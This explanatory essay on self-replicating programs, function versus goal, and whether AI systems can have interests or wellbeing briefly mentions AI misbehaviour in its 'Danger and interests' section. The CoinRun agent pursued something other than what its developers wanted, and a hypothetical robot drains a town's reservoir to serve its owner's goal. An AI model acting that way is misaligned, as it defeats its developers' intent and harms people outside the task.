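Researchers filled a computer's memory with 131,072 strings of 64 random bytes. Ten of the 256 possible byte values were instructions in a very simple programming language, which did things like copy a byte from one place to another or repeat a step. The rest did nothing. The computer repeatedly joined two strings end to end, ran the result as a program, then separated the halves and put them back. Because instructions and data shared the same space, a program could overwrite itself or the string joined to it. The researchers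 gave no reward and set no target.

Very little happened at first, but in about 40 per cent of runs, programs that copied themselves appeared and took over within 16,000 rounds. They also arose without random mutations, so the programs' changes to one another were enough to produce them. The takeover can be fast because a program that copies itself over its partner turns one copy into two. If a perfect copier doubled in number every round, one copy would become 131,072 in only 17 rounds, though growth would actually slow as copies began to meet one another.

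The result depends on the programming language. In one very minimal language, the researchers could write self-copying programs by hand, but none appeared spontaneously.

On a selectionist theory, the copying instructions in an established replicator arguably have a function, because they exist as a result of what earlier copies did. The researchers built the conditions but didn't choose this function, so it is hard to identify anyone whose purposes gave it to the program. Having a function doesn't mean that the program has a goal, though. If a changed byte sends the copy to the wrong place, a simple replicator does nothing to correct the mistake, and in this respect it is more like a zebra's stripes than a bacterium.

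The organisational account is more demanding. The replicators keep their pattern in existence, but the computer runs their instructions, and they do nothing to maintain the computer. Hamidi and Deacon raise a similar objection to theories on which life began with a self-copying molecule, since a template does nothing without a system to interpret it. Computers wear out and the laws of chemistry don't, so the replicators' dependence on a computer differs from a cell's dependence on those laws, even if the programming language is seen as the replicators' chemistry. A program would more plausibly count as maintaining itself if its activity paid for the electricity and repairs it needed.

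Self-modifying programs have since become a practical tool. Hamidi and Deacon point to recent AI agents that rewrite themselves and keep an archive of variants, including weaker ones that may later lead to breakthroughs. Developers usually keep or discard these variants according to their scores on tasks that people chose. The agents are therefore more like sheepdogs, which people bred for herding, than like the replicators, which nobody was selecting.

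### Danger and interests

How dangerous a system is depends on what it pursues and what it is able to do, whoever the goal belongs to. A homing torpedo can sink a ship even though a navy chose its target, and the sleeper's robot might drain a town's reservoir to cool her capsule even though its goal came from her. Whoever supplied a goal may also be unable to change what the system does. The sleeper can't change her mind while she is unconscious, and the CoinRun agent ran past the coin even though its developers wanted it to get the coin. A system can also have purposes of its own and do little harm, as the bacteria in yoghurt do.

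Unlike a goal, an interest concerns what is good or bad for whatever has it, which usually gives others a reason to take it into account. The philosopher Peter Singer thinks only beings that can suffer or enjoy things have interests. On his view, a machine that felt nothing would have no interests, however well it maintained itself and however persistently it pursued its goals.

Goldstein and Cameron Domenico Kirk-Giannini argue in *AI Wellbeing* that some existing agents built from language models may have wellbeing, because they plausibly have desires that can be satisfied or frustrated. They also argue that wellbeing may not require consciousness. *Taking AI Welfare Seriously* (2024), by Robert Long, Jeff Sebo and colleagues, treats consciousness and robust agency as separate reasons why an AI system might matter morally.

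David Chalmers offers a thought experiment against Singer's view. He imagines Vulcans, who are conscious and have serious projects but feel no pleasure, pain or emotion. Killing one to save an hour on the way to work would seem monstrous, which suggests that interests don't require pleasure or suffering. But the Vulcans are still conscious, so the example doesn't show that goals create interests in a system with no experience. Anyone who thinks goals alone create interests also has to explain why a thermostat in a cold room isn't badly off.

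A being can have interests without having chosen its own purpose. Geneticists have engineered mice to develop tumours for research. These mice can still suffer, and their suffering is bad for them regardless of why they were made.
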